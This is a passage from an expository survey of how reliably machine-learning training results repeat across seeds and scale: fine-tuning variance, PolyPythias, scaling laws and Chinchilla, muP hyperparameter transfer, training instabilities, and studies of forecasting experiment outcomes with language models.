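The training method and the task also affect how much results vary between seeds. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares two adapter methods with one that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the pixels of an image given to the model as a prompt. On one task, the image method's three seeds scored between 68.4% and 83.2%, while each adapter method's scores varied by at most 1.6 points. With the same model on a set of math problems, the image method's three seeds ended within three points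 of each other, although the images had become quite different.

Liu, Xu and colleagues studied how models pick up political and religious opinions in post-training, the training that follows pretraining (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026). Their training data mixed answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions. They compared five training paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, or with both in either order.

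Models usually ended up more one-sided than their data. For example, when 60% of the example answers came from Democrats, one fine-tuned model sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it agreed with either group. The researchers repeated all five paths with three seeds on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and found this exaggeration with every seed. The size of the preference varied, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.012 to 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a shift from 60% to 72% can be anywhere from ten standard deviations to less than two.

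Unlike the other two methods, GRPO trains on answers that the model samples during training, which adds a source of randomness. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, but whether it also did so for a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure. Liu and colleagues used three seeds and one pair of groups, so their evidence that the exaggeration is repeatable is stronger than their evidence for ranking the methods by how much they vary.

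Fine-tuning can also make models less safe, and here too the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for four fine-tuned models, with five seeds per setting. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. But in the most extreme setting, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. A single run is therefore more reliable for checking whether fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards than for showing that its harmfulness score is below 0.8.

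### Which properties repeat

How much reruns differ depends on what the engineer measures. When BERT is fine-tuned on MNLI, accuracy varies between reruns by about one percentage point on ordinary test examples, but by more than 60 points on sentences with the subject and object swapped. An engineer could not have worked out either figure from the other.

A plausible rule is that a property repeats across runs when the training data determine it. Every reasoning example in the Greek data demonstrated reasoning in Greek, while few sentences in MNLI contradict the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggest training on data that cover more kinds of sentences. But the rule is easier to apply after seeing the results than before. For example, nearly all 100 models failed on passive sentences, and nobody seems to have predicted that results on this type would be consistent while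 results on the other four varied.

Researchers knew early that fine-tuning was unstable. BERT's developers fine-tuned it several times and kept the model that did best on the validation set. But they and others misjudged the cause, even though the bias correction missing from BERT's optimizer was a published part of Adam. After Mosbach and colleagues' work, engineers could expect the failures and largely prevent them.

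Variation in behaviours that the usual test doesn't cover is harder to measure, because someone has to think of each behaviour and then test it on several models. Three seeds are usually too few to find occasional failures. If one run in ten has some fault, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will have it, and an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

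## Large pretraining runs: what small runs can predict

D'Amour and colleagues could pretrain BERT five times because it is small. A company pretrains a leading language model only once, over weeks or months, and must choose the model's size, the amount of text and the learning rate beforehand, basing those choices on smaller runs. If small runs reliably predict large ones, engineers know a lot about how changes affect training, even if individual scores vary a lot with the seed. Pretraining provides the best evidence that they do, along with some clear cases where people drew wrong conclusions from small runs.

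### Fifty runs of five small models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much pretraining varies with the seed. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public data and code. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights. They trained each size with nine new seeds, which made ten runs per size with the originals. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. The seed changed the starting weights and the way the program shuffled and packed the documents.

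Models of the same size mostly developed alike across runs. At every size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose above chance at around step 1,000, and at all but the largest size, it dipped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers also used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases. The ten runs with 160 million weights entered their last phase at step 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1,600 steps.

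They flagged a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs qualified. Both were among the ten largest models, which had 410 million weights, and both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would be among the ten largest models only about 4% of the time. Outliers therefore probably become more common with size, though two cases are weak evidence.

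As with the image classifiers, models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but often differed in which questions they got right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the models' answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, two models with that κ choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

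The two bad runs entered one of the phases too early, long before their scores dropped, which suggests that an engineer could catch such runs in time. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy from its phases, and stopping a bad run at that point would save only about a sixth of the computation.

### Half a point or nine points

Three studies of larger models report very different amounts of variation.

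Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 1 to 3 points on most other tests of this kind. They varied by up to 9 points on tests where the model has to write out an answer. Changing only the starting weights produced similar variation. He concludes that many comparisons between architectures at this scale are unreliable, since gains of about 2% often come from the seed.

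Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens with three seeds and got average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, report a smaller spread for a model with 1.6 billion weights, with three averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

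| Weights | Runs | What differed between runs | Tokens per step | Score | Gap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8 | Starting weights, data order | 0.2 million | Each test separately | Up to 4 points (9 for written answers) |
| 3 billion | 3 | Starting weights, data order | 2.1 million | Average of ten tests and six checkpoints | 0.5 points |
| 1.6 billion | 3 | Data in the last tenth of training | 4 million | Average of ten tests | 0.2 points |

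Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues took one model at 90% of training and finished it three times on different text, so all three versions shared their starting weights and most of their history. Summers and Dinneen had found in image classifiers that the spread is smaller when randomness enters later in training, so the 0.1 is best read as a lower limit on the spread between full runs. Even among Gao's three versions, scores on one of the ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

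Averaging explains much of the rest. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' results for individual seeds, scores ranged from 32.0 to 34.0 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 48.1 to 49.4 on LAMBADA. Their overall score averages four groups of tests, ten tests in all. If the errors on different tests were independent, the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, and the measured value is 0.25. The overall score is therefore roughly as steady as an average of ten noisy tests would be.

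They also averaged each score over six checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from the second half of the run. This matters most for BLiMP, a test of grammar. In one comparison of two training methods, the new method led on BLiMP by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but trailed by 0.3 points on the six-checkpoint average. In 6 of their 12 comparisons, the method that was ahead on BLiMP at the last checkpoint was behind on the six-checkpoint average. On the overall average of the ten tests, the same method was ahead either way in every comparison.

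Averaging does not fully explain why scores varied less in the larger model. The gap between the best and worst runs is typically 2.85 standard deviations for eight runs and 1.7 for three. If Allen-Zhu's 4-point swing on LAMBADA is the gap across eight runs, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, twice the 0.7 in the larger model. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute their stable results partly to large batches, which make each gradient less noisy, and their batches were about ten times the size of Allen-Zhu's. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in model size, data and length of training, and neither varied the batch size to check. Noisy gradients also can't be the only cause, since changing the starting weights alone moved Allen-Zhu's scores.

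By the sample-size formula from the section on reinforcement learning, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 31 runs per method when the standard deviation is 1.4 points, but only one when it is 0.25. The 0.25 estimate is close to the 0.21 that Zhao and colleagues measured for an average of 12 tests, but it comes from only three runs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 1.6. A single large run is reasonable evidence for a gain of a point or more in a broad average, but weak evidence for a 2-point gain on one test.

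### A forecast made in advance

A small spread between reruns shows that large runs are repeatable. Choosing settings for a large run also requires knowing how results change with size. The main tool for this is the scaling law, a formula fitted to small runs and extrapolated to larger ones.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that, with enough text, the loss followed a power law in the number of weights N:

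L ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant from the fit. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, which is 0.84, so it falls by 16% each time. They found similar laws for the amount of text and the amount of computation.

An engineer can use such a law to predict the loss of a large run before paying for it. Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and reach losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase in computation has multiplied the loss by 0.9. If that continues, a run with 10,000 units will reach a loss of 3.24 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 2.62.

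According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI researchers fitted a power law to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. The power law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The researchers also recorded a forecast of its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using only information available before training began, and the forecast was close.

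This is the kind of evidence described in the first section, a correct prediction about an expensive run, made before the result was known. Such predictions are harder than they look, because loss falls so slowly with added computation that a small error in the forecast corresponds to a large difference in computation. In the invented example, a 1% error in the forecast is as large as the change in loss from changing the computation by 25%.

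The GPT-4 forecast is limited evidence. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its data or the details of the small runs, so nobody outside the company can repeat the forecast. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish, and might have left out any that failed.

The GPT-4 technical report gives an example of a behaviour that small models did not predict. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, ignoring how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 did well. Loss changes smoothly partly because it is an average over a huge number of predictions. Forecasting a particular behaviour from loss is much less reliable than forecasting loss itself.

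### Twenty-nine times or ten times

Companies also used scaling laws to decide how to spend their computation. Training a transformer takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. With a fixed budget C, a larger model has to train on less text. The question is which combination gives the lowest loss.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that it grows roughly as C^0.5. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the first exponent implies a model about 29 times larger, and the second about 10 times larger.

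| Rule | Weights grow by | Tokens grow by |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times | 10 times |

One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used makes it easy to see where the exponent comes from. They fitted the loss with

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third the cost of having finite text. Their fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At the best split, a small shift of computation from text to weights leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives

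N ∝ C^( β / (α + β) )

With the rounded values above, the exponent is 0.45. The other two methods gave 0.49 and 0.50.

The team then tested the rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

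For about two years, some of the most expensive models in the world were too large for the amount of text they trained on. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The mistake was hard to notice because it raised the loss only modestly. With the published constants, the formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Both models lie on smooth curves, and an engineer who trained only models with Gopher's proportions would have found her forecasts accurate.

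### Errors in the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. To test this, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older law with small models and then changed one thing at a time. They found that carefully decaying the learning rate was not essential and that three other details accounted for the gap.

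The first concerns how to count computation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in a transformer's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This makes little difference for a large model. But in a model with four layers and a width of 256, the last layer has 13 million weights for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while the rest of the network has about 3 million. Leaving out the last layer makes tiny models appear to use several times less computation than they do. The fit then favors models that are too small when computation is limited, so the estimated best size grows too steeply as computation increases.

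Warm-up distorted the law in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps in every run, which is about 1.6 billion tokens with their batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. By the Chinchilla proportion of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 79 million weights should finish training in that time. Short runs spent much or all of their useful training with a learning rate that was still too low. With little compute, only a smaller model could train long enough to get past the warm-up, so small models again appeared to be the best choice.

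The third detail was the optimizer settings, which in the work of Kaplan and colleagues did not suit every model size equally well. When Porian and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and Adam's β₂ for different model sizes, the remaining gap closed and their exponent agreed well with the one from Hoffmann and colleagues.

The episode resembles the LSTM's losses to rival architectures in less careful comparisons, with small models in the LSTM's place. Uneven tuning and accounting across model sizes produced a law that was wrong, though it was smooth and fitted its data well. The correction was right about the effect but partly wrong about the cause, which others correctly identified two years later.

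### Carrying a learning rate to a wider network

If the best settings change with model size, an engineer who tunes a small model needs a rule for converting them. The rule for adjusting the learning rate to the network's width follows from fairly simple algebra.

A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each about 1 in size and multiplied by its own weight. Standard recipes draw the starting weights with variance 1/n, so the sum is about 1 in size at any width. Adam then moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, in whichever direction lowers the loss. These moves all push the sum the same way, so a single step changes it by about η × n. The table shows this for two ways of setting η.

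| Width n | Change with η = 0.001 | Change with η = 0.256/n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.26 |

With a fixed learning rate, one step at a width of 4,096 changes the sum by about four times its original size, and training is likely to diverge. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the change the same size at every width.

The input and output layers need different rules. The input layer's number of inputs doesn't grow with the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. At the output, a coordinated change of size δ in all n hidden units, each multiplied by a weight of about 1/√n, changes the result by about √n × δ. Starting with output weights of about 1/n removes this dependence on width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the full set of rules, called the maximal update parametrization or muP, and proves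 that they keep every layer learning at a sensible rate in very wide networks.

The theory predicts that under muP the best learning rate will be the same at every width. Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers with widths from 128 into the thousands. The best learning rate fell as the models widened under the standard rules but stayed the same under muP. They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its hyperparameters, without further tuning, to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% of the computation needed to pretrain it once.

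The published GPT-3 model had probably received much less tuning than the model it was compared with, a weakness this comparison shares with many in earlier sections. The comparison is good evidence that the transferred settings worked well, but weaker evidence that they were the best possible. A direct search at 6.7 billion weights would show whether they were, but the method is meant to avoid that search.

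The proof also covers only width. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that settings often transferred across depth, batch size and training length too, but settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer reliably.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to depth in *Don't be lazy*. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a coordinated change in all L layers adds up just as a change across n inputs does. Their rules, called CompleteP, divide each layer's contribution by L. They report that this let settings transfer across depth and used 12% to 34% less computation than the best earlier rules. Later in 2025, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues) combined rules for all these dimensions and let different parts of the network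 have their own settings.

Many researchers still adjust the learning rate for larger models by experience. For stability, Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered it from 0.0005 for models with up to 3 billion weights to 0.0003 for 7 billion, and Gao and colleagues lowered it from 0.003 to 0.0005 between 3 and 8 billion. The larger networks were 1.4 and 1.3 times as wide as the next smaller ones, so the theoretical rule of scaling the learning rate in inverse proportion to width would have cut it by about 29% and 25%. The actual cuts were 40% and 83%, which shows how far common practice can be from the rule. These gaps don't contradict the theory, because the recipes differed in other ways between sizes and the smaller models' learning rates may not have been optimal.

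### Reproducing large failures in small models

Large models sometimes diverge with settings that work well at smaller sizes, and the cause is hard to find when a large run is too expensive to repeat. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to study such failures with less compute.

One failure involves attention. For each word, a transformer scores every earlier word, then exponentiates the scores and scales them into weights that sum to 1. If two words have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995% of the weight. In some large runs the scores grow until attention depends almost entirely on one word, and training breaks down. Wortsman and colleagues found that the same thing happens in small models if the learning rate is high enough. The fix used in large models, normalizing the two lists of numbers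 that produce each score, also worked in the small ones. So did a fix for a second failure, in which the model's scores for possible next words drift.

The small model is useful because it fails for the same reason as the large one, so an engineer can test fixes on it with little compute. In the experiments, muP kept the best learning rate stable as models grew but did not make training more tolerant of learning rates above it, so muP does not solve every problem of scale.

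They also predicted a training failure. The gradient for each weight tends to shrink as models grow. By extending this trend from small models, they could tell at what size the gradients would become comparable to ε, the constant in Adam's denominator. At that size, the steps become too small and the loss stops improving as it should. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ fixed the problem. Unlike in the optimizer comparisons, the researchers knew in advance when ε would matter.

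A small model can stand in for a large one only if researchers know which failure to look for. Van der Wal and colleagues found loss spikes at 410 million weights, along with sharp changes in statistics of the weight matrices, but left the mechanism for future work. Until researchers know how to trigger the same spikes at 14 million weights, they can't use small runs to test a fix.

### Which answers survive a change of size

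Some effects found in small runs carry over well to larger ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied pre-pretraining, in which a model trains for 500 steps on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before training on any text. Earlier experiments had shown benefits in models with up to 1 billion weights trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens. In the new experiments, the gain on the ten tests, averaged over four mixtures of training text, was 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. On one mixture at 3 billion weights, three pairs of runs with different seeds gave gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. A control that spent the 500 steps on ordinary text gained almost nothing. At 7 billion weights, the gain was 1 point at the end of training, but this is less certain because it comes from a single pair of runs.

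The small experiments correctly predicted that the trick would work at a larger size, but researchers drew the wrong conclusion from them about why. They had argued that brackets teach a model something about the nested structure of grammar. However, the larger models with better average scores were not consistently better on BLiMP, and artificial sequences without any grammar helped about as much as brackets when they improved the model's ability to retrieve earlier parts of a text.

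Other effects change with size. HybridNorm helped a smaller transformer but made a larger one diverge, and the matrix-based optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. A real effect can also be too small to see in a small run. Allen-Zhu could not tell whether his Canon layers, which mix information between neighboring tokens, improved a standard transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on ordinary text. He had seen clear gains on artificial tasks designed to test one skill at a time, and he reports the same gains on ordinary text in models with 1 to 8 billion weights trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. If others confirm this, a well-chosen artificial task can predict a large run better than a smaller copy of that run does. He designed both the tasks and the layers, so independent tests would be useful.

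This is strong evidence against the claim that people who train large models have only shallow knowledge of what they are doing. They can predict the loss of a run thousands of times larger than any they have made with the same recipe, and they can convert a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one. Transfer was a problem in every earlier case, and they handle it better here than researchers did with PPO or searched cells.

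But the two achievements differ in depth, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense of how wide a range of changes an explanation covers. A scaling law is reliable only for changes in size, with the rest of the recipe held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues' law failed when others changed the warm-up and the tuning, and no one could have predicted this from the fit. The rule for the learning rate comes from an argument about how updates add up, so an engineer can also use that argument to predict where the rule will fail, for example in a layer whose number of inputs doesn't grow with the width.

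Neither tool helps much with events that do not occur in small models. None of the 40 PolyPythias runs with 160 million weights or fewer had an outlying result, but two of the ten runs with 410 million weights did. With only ten runs, the true rate at that size could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, a wide range for anyone deciding whether to spend a year's computing budget on a single run.

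## Predicting the results of training experiments before running them

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss showed that engineers can predict the result of a much larger run if the rest of the recipe stays the same. Changes to the recipe itself, such as adding a regularization method or switching the optimizer, are harder to forecast. In earlier sections, the evidence of what researchers expected from such changes came mostly from their publications. A more direct method is to ask for a prediction before running the experiment. Since 2025 several groups have done this for hundreds of changes, mostly asking language models and only rarely people.

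### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took the questions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* from conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two methods compared in the same paper, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and the task is to predict which did better. The right answer is the method that won on more of that paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and students checked the 1,585 test questions against the original papers.

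They then put 45 of these questions to 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. Five researchers answered the questions on each of five topics, taking about nine minutes per question, and two-thirds of them had published on their topic. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%), about the same as random guessing. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and could search earlier papers got 29 right (64.4%).

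When Wen and colleagues counted only the best researcher on each topic, the human score rose to 60.0%. They picked the best researchers using the same questions used to score them, which rewards luck, so the higher score is weak evidence that a few people can predict results. Each topic had about nine questions. If five people answer nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them gets 69% right on average.

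The researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for groups of five people tossing coins (agreement is high even by chance because each person's own vote counts toward the majority). They therefore shared some opinions, but these did not help them. One may have been a preference for mathematics, because they often chose the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one.

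*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a similar result from web design. Fifteen experts predicted the outcomes of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which does better. The experts agreed with one another far more than chance would produce (Cohen's κ of 0.53), but their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests, so agreement among experts is weak evidence that they know what works.

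### What a score at chance proves

The experiment is too small to show that researchers don't know which methods work. With 45 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the majority's score runs from 35% to 63%, so the researchers may be somewhat better than chance. The model's lead of seven questions is also uncertain. If its mistakes were unrelated to the researchers', two equally good forecasters would differ by that much about one time in five.

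The 45 pairs were also a challenging subset, according to Wen and colleagues. Their model scored 77% on the full test set, 13 points higher than on these pairs. It is not known how the researchers would have done on the other pairs.

Each question compared whole methods, which combine many choices. An engineer who knows exactly what warm-up or weight decay does may have no advantage in guessing which of two methods performs better. A low score on such questions is therefore weak evidence about whether she can predict the effect of a single setting.

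The answer key can also be wrong, because published results depend on tuning as well as design. For example, a question based on Zoph and Le's 2016 paper would have counted "LSTM" as the wrong answer, although the LSTM did better once it was properly tuned. Taking the majority result over several benchmarks reduces the noise from seeds, but it can't correct for an untuned baseline.

This also affects how to read the model's 77% accuracy. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's training data ended, so earlier papers must contain considerable information about which methods would win later. But the model may have learned to predict which method a paper will report as the winner, even against weak baselines, rather than which method is better. Wen and colleagues tested for several shortcuts. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won, or on whether they attached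 the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea, but the model slightly favored longer descriptions. The model was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a smaller model with 8 billion weights on pairs of entries from public leaderboards. It got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But leaderboard entries usually come from different papers, and Wen and colleagues had avoided comparing methods across papers because differences in settings could determine which method did better.

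### Experience with hyperparameters

Nobody seems to have published the simplest version of the test, in which people write down what a hyperparameter change will do before the run starts. The closest study, *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020), measured how well people tune hyperparameters. It gave 31 people up to two hours each to get the highest accuracy they could from a small image classifier. They could set 15 hyperparameters, and everyone used the same network, type of processor and random seed. The settings mattered a great deal, since accuracy over 320 random combinations averaged 41.8% with a standard deviation of 24.3 points.

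People with more months of experience reached higher accuracy and needed fewer attempts. The rank correlation between experience and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Most experienced people started with the 11 optional settings at their defaults, while beginners changed them immediately. Everyone who started from the defaults ended with an accuracy above 50%.

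Ylikoski counts the ability to control a thing as a sign of understanding it, and the experienced participants in Anand and colleagues' experiment could control training better than beginners could. But someone can know that a default hyperparameter value works without knowing what would happen at ten times that value. Participants saw the accuracy after each run. If they had also had to guess it beforehand, the experiment would have directly measured how well they knew what different hyperparameter values would do.

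### Guessing the size of a change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict numerical results rather than winners. For each of eight past contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, they started with a program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. Language models then proposed single changes, such as stronger regularization or an extra column of data, and wrote the code for them. The researchers asked for changes that would raise the score in half of the proposals, and for plausible changes that would lower it in the other half.

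Five language models then received the task, the program, its score and the change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 changes. The unit in the table is the standard deviation of the actual score changes on the same task. R² is the share of the variation in the results that a straight line relating predictions to results accounts for.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Average prediction when the real change was 1 | Average real change when the prediction was 1 |
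|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.6 |

The best model accounted for about half of the variation and got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Many changes had almost no effect, and their direction may depend on chance. Every model did better when the researchers left out these changes.

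Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes because the values in the fourth column are below 1, but any forecaster who is unsure will show this pattern. Suppose two changes look equally promising beforehand, and one raises the score by 2 while the other does nothing. The best forecast for both is 1, which is half the size of the large effect. A better test of whether the forecasts are too small is the average real change when a model predicted a change of 1. The last column gives this average, calculated by dividing R² by the value in the fourth column. For Opus 5.5 it was 0.8, so its forecasts were somewhat too large, and the other models overestimated more.

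Forecasts can draw on very different kinds of knowledge. In one published example, a contest asked which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the change being tested added a column recording whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96, and the real gain was 2.75. Only a successful request has a giver, so the column reveals whether the request succeeded, and noticing this takes no knowledge of training.

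The other example comes from a contest on identifying dog breeds. Astra was asked for a change that would hurt the score and proposed regularizing a classifier ten times more strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. Astra also had to write down why someone might support the change, and answered that the classifier had 2,048 correlated inputs and few examples of each breed. That is a standard reason to regularize more strongly, and it may well explain the gain that neither model expected.

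The study is weaker evidence about neural networks than it appears. Some of the programs contained no neural network, including one that used word counts with a simple statistical classifier. The contests are public, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of good solutions. Bansal and colleagues also ran each change only once, so they don't know how high a perfect forecaster's R² could be. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests predictions of 1,173 results, the researchers addressed this problem by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds to estimate the error that even a perfect forecaster would make.

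The way each change was coded affected the results less than one might expect from the three versions of TRPO. In a separate test, two models each wrote code for the same 66 proposals, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a unit of each other.

### Records of past experiments

The forecasters in that study had never seen the results of other changes to the same program. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing such results helps. The study collected 2,653 records from nine environments. Each environment is a fixed reference recipe, and each record describes a change to that recipe and the resulting improvement or decline. Producing the records took about 172,000 processor-hours. Six environments pretrain small language models, two train existing models further on math or code, and one tunes the speed of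 a finished model.

Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of new changes with and without records in its prompt. For comparison, a nearest-neighbour method found the past changes most similar to each new one and predicted the median of their gains. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains. The values in the first column differ because the two rows cover different sets of environments.

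| Source of the records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same environment | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Other environments | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Records from the same environment improved the ranking in all five environments tested, including one with only 34 records. They also mattered more than the choice of language model. In one environment the researchers compared 13 models, and the worst model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the best without them (0.62). Without records, making Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

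The forecasts are useful, including for AI agents that choose their own experiments. When Opus 5 picked three changes out of 16, having records from the same environment reduced the gain it missed by 58% on average. Scoring all 16 changes cost about $6, while running a typical one cost about $127.

### The Muon example

Nearest neighbours did badly with records from other environments, and one case shows why. The method had to predict the effect of using a variant of the Muon optimizer in Nanochat, a small language model whose reference recipe already uses Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of loss). The change made the model worse by 0.036, close to the 0.035 that Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

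The nearest-neighbour method went wrong because it treated changes with similar descriptions as the same change. A recipe with a weaker optimizer may gain a lot from Muon, but in Nanochat the variant replaced a version of Muon that the recipe's developers had presumably already tuned, so there was much less to gain. The equation for plant height in the first section has the same weakness, because the effect of adding fertilizer depends on how much is already in the soil.

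The loss was more than six times the standard deviation between reruns of the Nanochat reference (0.0057), so seed noise can't explain it. But Opus 5 was lucky to come so close. Without records, its forecasts for Nanochat missed by an average of 0.028.

Records from other environments improved Opus 5's ranking of the changes on all five targets, though the gain was clearly larger than chance on only three. They only slightly improved its estimates of the size of the effects, with the average error falling from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte and rising on one target. A forecaster who knew the exact average effect of every change would still miss by about 0.004, because the results vary with the seed.

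### Forecasting the rest of a training curve

An engineer can also try to predict, partway through a run, how it will end. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first fifth of each, together with its settings, description and code. A forecast scores 0 if it is no better than repeating the last value seen and 1 if it is perfect.

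On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and a curve-fitting method that was given only the numbers scored 0.62, so extending these curves takes little knowledge of training. Reward curves from reinforcement learning are noisier, and on those the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. About a third of that lead came from giving the model the description and code.

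No method reliably predicted that a run was about to fail. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, no general method caught more than 41% of the failures.

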